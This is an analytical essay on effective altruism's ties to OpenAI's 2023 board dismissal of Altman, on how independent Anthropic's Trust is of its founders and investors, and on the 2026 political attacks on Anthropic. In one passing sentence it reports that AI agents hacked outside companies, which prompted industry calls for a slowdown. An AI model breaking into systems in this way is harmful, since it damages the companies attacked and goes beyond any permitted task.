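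A critic could reasonably infer that Toner gave the company's survival less weight than Sutskever did, and her beliefs about AI may be why. But WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to reduce internal problems and had not foreseen the upheaval, so they can hardly have accepted OpenAI's destruction as a consequence of their decision. Marcus also distinguishes what the board was prepared to accept in the worst case from what it wanted. When nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the directors let Altman return, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company's end would be welcome.

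The talks with Anthropic are the most troubling of the three episodes. On the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered none of the others opposing it and thought Toner was the most supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

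This is roughly what someone would expect if they believed that the movement had planned to hand OpenAI to its friends. Toner had links to Anthropic through Karnofsky's marriage and Moskovitz's investment. She should have disclosed them before any vote on a merger, and there would have been a good case for her to recuse herself.

But a merger planned before the dismissal should have left some trace from that time, and none has come to light. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman out for a year, did not want the merger. OpenAI also had a business reason to talk to Anthropic that weekend, because it had lost its chief executive and its president, and the Amodeis had run an AI company and had worked at OpenAI. According to Sutskever, even D'Angelo did not object. The talks look more like a search for a rescuer after the dismissal had gone wrong.

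### Four votes

Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. Altman and Brockman would not vote for it, so any one of the other four directors could have blocked it. On the earlier nine-member board, the same four would have been one vote short. The departures Sutskever had been waiting for therefore made the dismissal possible, regardless of what anyone believed about AI.

The dismissal needed the votes of both the two directors with clear movement ties, Toner and McCauley, and the two without. Replacing Toner and McCauley might well have changed the outcome. Suppose two outsiders had held their seats, each with an 80% chance of finding the case against Altman persuasive. If they decided independently, both would have voted to dismiss him 64% of the time. At 50% each, the figure falls to 25%. The percentages are invented, but they show that a different board could have kept Altman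 even if all four directors voted purely on whether they trusted him.

The vote count doesn't show why the directors voted as they did. A loyal chief scientist in Sutskever's seat would also have saved Altman, but that doesn't mean the vote was about Sutskever's philosophy of research. To show that the ties caused the dismissal, a critic needs evidence that Toner or McCauley would have voted differently without them. The paper and the remark about destruction come closest, but the testimony about Altman's honesty is enough to explain the votes. The ties may have affected how the two women weighed that testimony, but they were probably not the main cause of the dismissal.

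### Haste and secrecy

The directors' backgrounds more plausibly affected how they carried out the dismissal. WilmerHale found that they acted on a short timetable, without advance notice to important people outside the board, a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. In his memo he had suggested that they talk to certain employees, but he could not remember discussing with the other directors whether to do so.

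Toner and McCauley had not made their careers in large companies, which may have contributed. But effective altruism prides itself on weighing evidence, so it should have taught them not to skip interviews. D'Angelo went along with the plan despite having run Quora for years. Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since its founding and was the director best placed to predict the staff's reaction, yet he did not expect them to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's removal.

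The secrecy came mostly from distrust of Altman. Sutskever did not send him the memo because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the others by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. Directors who think their chief executive will manipulate any process he knows about have a reason to act quickly and in private, whatever their philosophy. These precautions also left employees and investors with no evidence that Altman had done anything wrong.

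Beliefs about the mission probably mattered more once the crisis had begun. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner told the executives that its destruction might be acceptable. She may have been right about OpenAI's legal purpose, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs depended on the company. Employees quoted the remark against the board in their letter.

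### How opponents used the ties

The directors' ties to effective altruism hurt them most after the vote. The board had published one sentence of explanation and withheld Sutskever's memo, so other people supplied explanations. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Investors such as Khosla blamed effective altruism within days. If the board had released the memo's first page that weekend, critics would have had to argue about whether Altman lied, though they might still have won because so much of the memo was second-hand.

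The accusation could be useful whether or not it was true, but it probably wasn't decisive. Employees had other reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty to him and the value of their shares, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure of its own kind. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that lawyers asked him about the remark at the trial.

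OpenAI has changed how it treats its former directors' ties to effective altruism. Before the dismissal, its spokesman denied that any of the outside directors were effective altruists. At Sutskever's deposition two years later, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the company, asked him to confirm that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, that Open Philanthropy was associated with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever, whose vote Toner had needed, said he had only "vague knowledge" that she had been connected with Open Philanthropy.

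## Whether Anthropic's first trustees were independent of its founders

The obvious worry about Anthropic's Trust is that its first members were too close to the people running the company. Anthropic's founders themselves had ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei had signed the movement's giving pledge, advised its largest funder and shared a house with one of the future trustees. At OpenAI, Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement set them apart from Altman, who was not an effective altruist and whose work they oversaw. Critics of that board thought the directors were too loyal to people outside the company.

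The charge of ideological capture hardly applies to a trustee who agrees with Dario Amodei about AI, because that trustee is not following a doctrine at odds with the company's purpose. But the Trust exists partly in case the founders abandon that purpose or misjudge what it requires, and trustees who share the founders' friends and assumptions may be slow to notice if they do.

### The founders' links to the movement

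Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and his sister Daniela has said that he was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, before effective altruism had a name.

Dario Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while Karnofsky ran it, and the three lived together. The 2017 wedding website of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". In 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where his wife was president, and helped write its safety rules. The trustees were there to monitor whether the company followed those rules.

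Three of the movement's largest donors were early investors in Anthropic: Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Many early and senior employees considered themselves effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. He was not a trustee, and the Trust had not elected him. His job on the board was to oversee Dario and Daniela Amodei, but Daniela's husband had co-founded Open Philanthropy and run it for years. The Delaware judge who doubted the independence of the two Stanford professors in the Oracle case would probably have questioned Muehlhauser's too.

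Anthropic said Muehlhauser left to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. Some people who follow the company wished another safety-focused director had replaced him. They had a point, because he knew far more about AI risk than most company directors, but he was also badly placed to judge the Amodeis impartially.

Despite these links, some of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are effective altruists who think nobody should be building the kind of AI systems it develops. A trustee's career in the movement is therefore a poor guide to how the trustee would treat the founders, and a friendship with a founder is a better one.

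### Choosing the first trustees

Morley and colleagues write that the company chose the Trust's initial members. In other accounts, the board or the executives chose them, but the difference matters little because Dario and Daniela Amodei were executives who also sat on the board. The company looked for expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise, which the co-founders considered important to the mission.

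Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' involvement could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). It probably does both, because founders tend to pick people who understand the mission the way they do. That helps if investors try to change the mission, but not if the founders' own understanding is wrong.

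Anthropic's founders picked the first five trustees, as the founders of charities usually do. Their influence should fade as trustees elect their successors, an arrangement that Morley and colleagues compare to the boards of nonprofit hospitals. But it will fade slowly, because the trustees the founders picked will choose the next group.

The company also kept some influence because the trustees served one-year terms and had to consult it about appointments. A trustee who had angered Dario Amodei might need the votes of colleagues who had just heard his opinion, though they could ignore it. Morley and colleagues wrote of "a degree of independence" combined with a close working relationship, and never claimed that the trustees would be wholly separate from the company.

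### Independence from management and from investors

A trustee is independent of management if they could elect a director the founders dislike without losing a job, money or a friend. They are independent of investors if they could do the same with a director the stockholders dislike. A trustee can have one kind of independence without the other. For example, a retired judge who went to school with Dario Amodei could easily defy Amazon, an investor, but find it hard to defy Amodei.

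Anthropic designed the Trust mainly to protect trustees from investors' influence. In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic says the design insulates trustees from financial interest in the company and gives them "sufficient independence" to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. This protection doesn't address trustees' friendships with the founders.

The table rates the founding trustees on each kind of independence in 2023. The ratings are judgements based on public links.

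| Trustee | Independence from management | Independence from investors |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | High: no known personal link to the founders | Medium: RAND had grants from Open Philanthropy, which spends Moskovitz's money |
| Kanika Bahl | High: no known personal link | Medium: her charity relies on GiveWell's recommendations, many of which Moskovitz has funded |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Fairly high: had worked at GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded | Fairly high: had left GiveWell in 2022 |
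| Zach Robinson | Medium: no known personal link, but ran a charity at the centre of the founders' old circle | Medium: Moskovitz is the movement's largest donor |
| Paul Christiano | Low: Dario Amodei's former housemate and colleague | Fairly high: his advisory work for Open Philanthropy was in the past |

Only Christiano clearly lacked independence from the founders. He was also the trustee who knew most about AI safety, both because few people worked on the subject in the 2010s and many of them knew one another. Anthropic could have found an expert who, unlike him, had never lived with its chief executive, but it would have struggled to find one who had never met him. Christiano's blunt public warnings since joining the OpenAI Foundation's board suggest that he will criticise a company he is connected to, though criticising OpenAI, his former employer, is easier than criticising an old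 friend.

The other four had no known personal tie to a founder, so friendship with the founders cannot have decided the Trust's votes. If the founders had undue influence over these four, it came from selecting people who already agreed with them, which is hard to detect from a list of past jobs.

Charitable giving creates a less obvious problem. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so each founder owns about 1.4%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that people expected in October 2026, each stake would be worth about $21 billion, and the seven pledges would total roughly $120 billion.

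A trustee with no Anthropic shares can still run a charity that hopes for donations from the founders. Robinson led the Centre for Effective Altruism for about two years while he was a trustee, and someone there had very probably thought of the founders as possible donors. Shah and Bahl run global health organisations, which the founders might also support. The shares were worth far less in 2023, so this problem was small when Anthropic chose these trustees and grew while they served. Anthropic calls its trustees "financially disinterested", which is true of them personally, but their employers may have a financial interest.

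### How the trustees used their power

The trustees' actions are better evidence of their independence than their backgrounds, but they have done little in public except elect directors, and they did that slowly. From 2023 they could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and they did so in May 2024, when Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, joined as Muehlhauser left. They could elect a second director from that July and a third, giving them a majority, from November. The second director did not join until May 2025, and Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees were a majority until April 2026, about 17 months after the Trust could have had one.

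That majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps resigned on 22 May, and loops found the seat still vacant on 7 October. The trustees left it empty for more than four months, during which Dario Amodei, who breaks ties, could have cast the deciding vote.

The seat may have stayed empty for innocent reasons. Trustees have full-time jobs elsewhere, and it takes time to find someone qualified who has no competing business. The Trust was also short of members after Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Perhaps no vote in those months was close. Still, trustees who were worried about the founders would have treated an empty seat as urgent.

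People who have studied Anthropic's charter believe that one of the seats the Trust gained in November 2024 was Daniela Amodei's, and that the trustees left her in it. The evidence is indirect, and by October 2026 she held a seat that common stockholders elect. If they are right, the trustees used a power meant to check the founders to keep one of them on the board. Outsiders struggle to settle such questions because Anthropic has not always said who appointed each director. When it announced a new director in February 2026, it did not mention the Trust, and loops worked out by elimination that the Trust had elected him.

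Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred stockholders, who are investors. The Trust's directors could not have approved these decisions alone even with a majority of three out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%). The charter that loops examined in October 2026 no longer contained this rule, but loops thought that a private agreement with investors probably still gave the preferred stockholders' director some powers.

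Nobody has reported a disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management. The company promised the trustees information that could have led to one, including its safety evaluation results and a quarterly report on any failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. They also get advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees may have found nothing to object to, objected in private and got their way, or been afraid to object, and the public record doesn't show which.

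Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trustees would face such a test if the founders badly wanted a decision that the mission seemed to forbid. No such case is known, so the trustees' record does not show whether they would stand up to the founders.

### Who can overrule the Trust

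Independent trustees would achieve little if somebody else could cancel their powers. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can change the arrangement by agreement with the stockholders, and could also do so with the directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The threat to the trustees is that a supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without their consent.

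In 2024 a critic on LessWrong argued that stockholders might not have to use that power, because trustees who knew they would lose their positions or powers for doing something unpopular might never try. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority, although a single percentage would have been easy to disclose. The critic suspected that the company withheld the terms because they were weak, and suggested that an auditor could at least read the agreement and report on it.

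That suspicion was reasonable but unproven. Companies also keep agreements private out of habit or because investors ask them to. In the discussion that followed, someone argued that Amazon and Google would never have put billions into a company whose overseers could stop it for months. But investors can back a company they know might fail, and Amazon and Google may have thought a long pause unlikely whatever the trustees' powers.

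Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, gave a better answer that year. He said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they could not elect directors or count towards a supermajority to change the Trust's rules. The largest outside investors therefore could not abolish the Trust. But non-voting shares increase the weight of everyone else's votes, including those of Anthropic's founders. If investors with 30% of a company's shares cannot vote, a voting shareholder with 20% has almost 29% of the votes.

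The founders, who had never had extra voting power, sought it before the company went public. In August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing a special class of stock to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Trustees and founders wanted the same protection from investors, but the founders could also use their new votes against the trustees.

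Outsiders still could not tell how well the Trust was protected. In early October loops found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement. A second unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might have required the trustees to appoint particular directors. On 22 October Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its share prospectus four days later.

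Under the terms in the prospectus, new stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1% share, called Class F. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg. It disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

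The founders cannot use the Class F share to elect the Trust's four directors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, they would act together with the employees to overrule the Trust, so they seem to need their staff's support. Anthropic created another class of stock, with votes only on "certain limited matters", for employees other than the founders.

That is a real check, but OpenAI's experience suggests it is a weak one. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive over directors they did not know. Anthropic's employees may be different, since many joined because they were worried about AI, and some would probably listen if the trustees said the company had become reckless. But the trustees would have to persuade people who work for the founders every day.

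Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic eventually, because the founders' special share can lapse and the Trust's cannot. He thinks the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. If they are right that the most dangerous years are close, they would still be largely in control when the public most needs the Trust.

Anthropic replies that the founders are the right people to have this power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, quotes the prospectus as calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also reports that the company wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and that Anthropic declined to comment further. The founders may well be better stewards than the stock market, and their votes make it very hard for a hostile investor to get rid of the Trust. But these are reasons to trust the founders,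 and the Trust was supposed to be useful even to people who don't trust them.

Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. The key difference, Fortune (2026) reported in June, is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement. This gives investors a reason to prefer Anthropic's structure, but it makes the trustees less independent of them. Some later details favour the trustees. For instance, the Trust elected both directors on the board's safety and risk committee.

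The Trust's power helped one of the founders gain a formal role in choosing directors. Because the Trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on its nominating committee.

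It is also unclear whether the Trust's directors would decide the most important questions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The company has promised to show the board and the trustees its safety evaluations, so they would probably know about the danger. If management released the model anyway, the directors could dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did.

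## Anthropic's distancing from effective altruism and the political attacks

An AI company needs credibility with the government, investors, its own employees, safety researchers and the public. These audiences want different things, so a tie that helps with one can hurt with another. For example, Anthropic trustee Paul Christiano had previously advised Open Philanthropy on AI. That would suggest to a safety researcher that he knew the subject, but a Pentagon official in 2026 might have taken it as a sign that he was an opponent.

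When journalists ask Anthropic's leaders about effective altruism, they keep the movement at a distance.

### The denials

In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write its guidance on how Claude should behave, told Wired that she had met effective altruists there but it was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

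Daniela Amodei is entitled to decide whether she identifies with effective altruism, and she may have lost interest since 2017, when her wedding website described her as excited about it. "Outdated" was still a strange word for the movement when one of Anthropic's trustees headed its central organisation. Her remark about not being the expert is the hardest to accept. It may be literally true, but most readers would have taken it to mean that she knew little about the movement, and her husband co-founded its largest funder.

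Askell was describing the company rather than herself, so outsiders could check what she said.

### The argument about candour

A member of the movement's online forum did check, and accused Anthropic of not being consistently candid, the same fault that OpenAI's board had found in Altman. The critic listed the founders' personal links, the early and senior employees who considered themselves effective altruists, and three trustees then in office: Robinson, Shah and Bahl. Some items on the list were weak. For example, it included Anthropic's stated value of maximising good outcomes for humanity in the long run, which many organisations could have written.

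The critic thought an honest answer would have been that the movement's principles motivate many people at Anthropic. The evasive answer made the critic less confident that the company would be honest when the stakes were higher. The critic didn't mind that the Amodeis rejected the label, and didn't want Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist company.

One commenter defended both women, arguing that they had truthfully denied belonging to effective altruism's social community and had never denied wanting to do good. Dario Amodei and Askell had signed the giving pledge more than ten years earlier, when the movement was very different, and another early signatory had since decided that it had become too stupid for him. The commenter added that Wired had printed only 44 words from the two women, and that its article told readers about the early investors' links anyway.

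The critic replied that a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic would imagine a company like Google, where you might happen to meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. This is the better argument, because Askell's statement probably gave people the wrong idea even if it was accurate word for word. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist nearly conceded this in the comments. They called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though much less so than the movement's own organisations, and thought the quotations were misleading on their own. But they also sympathised with anyone facing a journalist who has searched their past for the most hypocritical thing they ever said.

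Other commenters were less troubled. One said that nearly all executives of large companies talk this way, so the interview was no reason to think worse of Anthropic. The comparison is fair, but Anthropic asks the public for more trust than most companies do. Another commenter thought one odd interview answer was too little evidence of a policy of deception, and people do often express themselves badly when they speak without preparation.

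The most useful defence distinguished a company that employs many Mormons from one that calls itself a Mormon company. Anthropic has good reasons not to call itself an effective altruist company, since some of its employees dislike effective altruism and its directors owe duties to stockholders who never committed to it. But an executive can explain that distinction without implying that Anthropic employs hardly any effective altruists.

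Forum members also argued about whether it was fair to bring up the wedding website. Some thought it wasn't, and one said that people had turned down leadership jobs in the movement because they didn't want strangers on the forum examining their private lives. Another replied that the more power people have over others, the less privacy they can expect on matters of public interest, and that a page written for many guests was never very private. The page is relevant here only because it shows that Daniela Amodei knew the movement well, though it doesn't show what she believed eight years later.

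### How many people know the label

Commenters disagreed about whether the label was worth avoiding. One thought that hardly anyone cared about effective altruism except its members and a few bad-faith critics, and that evasive answers only helped those critics. Another replied that many people in the AI industry disliked the movement, partly because they believed, wrongly in this commenter's view, that it was responsible for Altman's dismissal.

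The polling supports both of them, because they were talking about different audiences. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, an analysis of surveys from 2022 and 2023, estimates that the share is far lower than 1 in 5, because people often claim to recognise a term that merely sounds familiar. After checks on whether respondents had really heard of effective altruism or had a basic idea of what it meant, the estimate was about 3% of Americans, with a range of 1.7% to 4.4%. Under a stricter test, it was about 1%.

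People who knew the term "effective altruism" mostly liked it, even after FTX collapsed. This is only limited encouragement for the movement, because about 3% of people really knew the term, and those who can explain a philanthropic movement are probably unusually likely to support it. Awareness is higher in some places, perhaps above 10% at elite American universities. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of members of Congress or their staff, whose opinions may matter more to Anthropic than those of the few members of the public who know the term.

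These figures weaken the case for Anthropic's denials. About 97% of Americans had no opinion of effective altruism, so the company had little reason to worry about their views on it. Most of those who did have an opinion were officials, investors, engineers and journalists, who could find the founders' links to the movement in a few minutes.

Whether a denial does more harm than the tie depends on who hears it. Many safety researchers think well of the movement or belong to it, so the denial hurt Anthropic's standing with them, while the tie did not. A hostile official who looks up the facts will be able to complain about the denial as well as the tie. A denial helps with people who dislike effective altruism but won't look any further, and it avoids giving opponents a quotation for a headline. These benefits are small compared with a reputation for honesty, which Anthropic needs when it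 reports on the safety of its own models. Critics had already been quick to turn OpenAI's flat denial in 2023 against the company.

Prospective employees were also paying attention. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's leaders would be unhappy if 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, told people not to work there. Another complained that fewer people will see a reason to support the movement if companies take staff and money from it without acknowledging it.

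Anthropic's opponents within the movement also wanted distance, and asked effective altruists to keep the company out of conferences and stop advertising its jobs. Another commenter worried about the movement's credibility with policymakers. If effective altruists hope that sympathetic shareholders will give away billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, outsiders have good reason to discount what they say about AI regulation, and a rival such as OpenAI has a motive to point this out. In 2025 one commenter estimated that sympathetic shareholders held $5 billion to $30 billion or more in stock. The co-founders' pledges alone are now worth several times that, so the conflict of interest is more serious than when the forum discussed it.

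### The label in Washington

On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic and Dario Amodei in a post of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Peacock (2026) shared the post on the movement's forum the same day, in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*. Common Dreams reported that Hegseth also called the company's terms of service "defective altruism" and ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In the contract dispute behind the attack, Hegseth wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

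By invoking effective altruism, Hegseth presented a disagreement over contract terms as the work of a sect. Many people who have never heard of effective altruism object to autonomous weapons, and many others think a supplier shouldn't tell an army how to use what it buys. Calling the objection effective altruist doesn't help anyone decide which side is right.

Officials used the effective altruism label much more in September, when the debate had shifted to the pace of AI development. Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a slowdown after AI agents hacked outside companies. Donald Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's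 research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's "AI czar", made the more substantial complaint that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said it was pushing for tougher regulation, which could make it harder for the United States to compete. His point about competition deserves an answer, but its strength does not depend on effective altruism.

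That same month, a memo about the movement circulated inside the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, report that the author accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) The author named Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, and cited his sister's marriage to Karnofsky as part of "The Anthropic knot".

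The marriage is real, and so are Dario Amodei's early links to the movement. Calling him one of its builders is an exaggeration, since MacAskill, Ord and their colleagues founded its organisations. But denying membership does not answer this kind of attack, because the author could prove the links without showing that either Amodei called themselves an effective altruist.

The hostility was also about politics and personality. According to Curi and Caputo, people in and around the White House thought Anthropic employed too many liberals and strange Californians, and officials had earlier advised against a meeting because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. Amodei had tried to answer the charge of partisanship in a 2025 statement, writing that Anthropic had hired both Republicans and Democrats and had former senior Trump officials on an advisory council. This might reassure people who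 worried that Anthropic was a Democratic company, but it wouldn't change the minds of those who thought it belonged to a cult.

A few days after the memo, Amodei's opponents were passing around a second document, which they hoped Trump would read before his dinner with Amodei. Nobody has established who wrote it. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reports that it accused Amodei of having "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", and of wrongly predicting huge job losses. These are ordinary political complaints that don't depend on effective altruism. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the dinner went ahead on Sunday 27 September. The effective altruist label had not stopped Trump from meeting Amodei, perhaps because the White House also wanted to use one of the country's best AI companies.

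### Founders and trustees

The reported attacks from Washington concerned the company, its founders and the movement in general, and none named a trustee. This is odd if the critics were really worried that effective altruists controlled Anthropic, because Robinson's post at the Centre for Effective Altruism was a far stronger formal tie than an old pledge or a sister's marriage. The forum critic had listed the trustees in 2025. But the memo was written to persuade Trump, and naming a famous chief executive suited that purpose better than naming a charity manager he had never heard of.

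Officials' treatment of Altman suggests that they chose their target first and looked for links to effective altruism afterwards. OpenAI had taken Open Philanthropy's money, and Altman joined the call for a slowdown, yet the officials did not describe him as an effective altruist. Amodei's closer links to the movement may explain part of the difference. But he had also fought the Pentagon for months, and Curi and Caputo write that Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Officials would probably have attacked him under another label if he had had no links to the movement.

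Any effect of these attacks on the Trust is hard to trace. Critics have read some of its later appointments as a response to the effective altruist label, but the September attacks did not target the trustees.

### The warning to investors

In October, Anthropic warned investors about political backlash in the prospectus for its share sale. It wrote that its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives" had attracted criticism from influential political figures and might continue to do so. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the consequences Anthropic thought possible, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" the month before. The company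 said it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy.

These passages are about what the company says and does and don't mention membership of a movement, which is probably the right way to see the risk. If Anthropic had no links to effective altruism but held the same views on surveillance and weapons, it would still have refused the Pentagon's terms and made the same enemies.

Investors can also lose money because of the label even if they don't care about it. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports the company's warning that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. At the start of October, The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a similar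 warning about customers and partners. A bank's purchasing manager may find effective altruism harmless, or not know what it is, and still hesitate to buy from a company that the government has called a security risk. Anthropic's credibility with the government therefore affects its credibility with people who don't share the government's opinion.

The prospectus also shows how hard it is to satisfy two audiences with one document. Nolan, a business reporter, thought its risk disclosures might be the wildest ever from a company going public, because Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, thought the company was playing down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. He also thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That description might reassure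 an investor, but it is a serious criticism for someone who hoped the trustees would stop a dangerous release.

### Guilt by association

Bankman-Fried is the easiest person to use against Anthropic, and the memo's author made sure to mention him. Strom (2026) goes further in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, an opinion article on the conservative site HotAir. Strom points out that Bankman-Fried led an early funding round for Anthropic, and he connects Amodei and nearly everyone in AI safety to the "creepy" group around FTX.

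Guilt by association treats one person's fault as evidence that an associate shares it. This reasoning fails when the connection could not have passed the fault on. Bankman-Fried committed fraud with his customers' money. Anthropic received cash when FTX bought its shares, but there is no sign that Amodei knew where FTX got the money or learned how to run a business from Bankman-Fried. Strom's reasoning would also make every other company FTX invested in suspect.

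Strom makes a better argument in the same article, that a circle of friends with the same financial interests runs the groups campaigning for AI regulation, and that their independence is "entirely made up". He overstates this, but anyone can test his claim about conflicts of interest by finding out who holds Anthropic shares and who pays the campaigners. The forum commenter who worried about the movement's stake in Anthropic had made a milder version of the same point.

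The memo's author also brought up the movement's less popular causes, including veganism and rights for digital minds, along with abortion. Curi and Caputo note that the author did not directly tie any of them to Amodei. Group membership can be weak evidence of a person's opinions. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. But Amodei has been giving interviews for years, and his own statements are far better evidence of his views than a survey of a movement he says he doesn't belong to.

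### The genetic fallacy

Michael's remark about a "deep-rooted ideology" and the memo's "AI-doom pipeline" rest on a different mistake, the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from without asking whether it is true. If effective altruists did fund most of the early research on AI risk, that would help explain why so many people now work on the subject, but it would have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

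Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. If only about 3% know what effective altruism is, very few of those 63% can have got the idea by joining the movement. Some may have absorbed it indirectly, from researchers whom the movement's donors supported. But there was also news of AI agents breaking into real companies, which could alarm people with no exposure to effective altruism.

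Forlini thinks the attacks on the movement are meant to discredit this wider anxiety before Congress turns it into law, and reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since they began. The hacking incidents and the industry's own warnings were in the news during the same weeks, so this growth doesn't show that the attacks backfired. The campaign's effect on the movement's own reputation isn't yet known either. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polls Americans about effective altruism, surveyed about 5,600 adults in its second large survey, but finished in April 2025, ten months before Hegseth's post.

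People who defend Anthropic can commit the same fallacy by dismissing a claim because of who made it. The memo came from a Trump adviser with an obvious purpose, but that doesn't change the fact that Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs crazy and dangerous. The investment is a reason to check the donor's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong.

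### When a background is fair evidence

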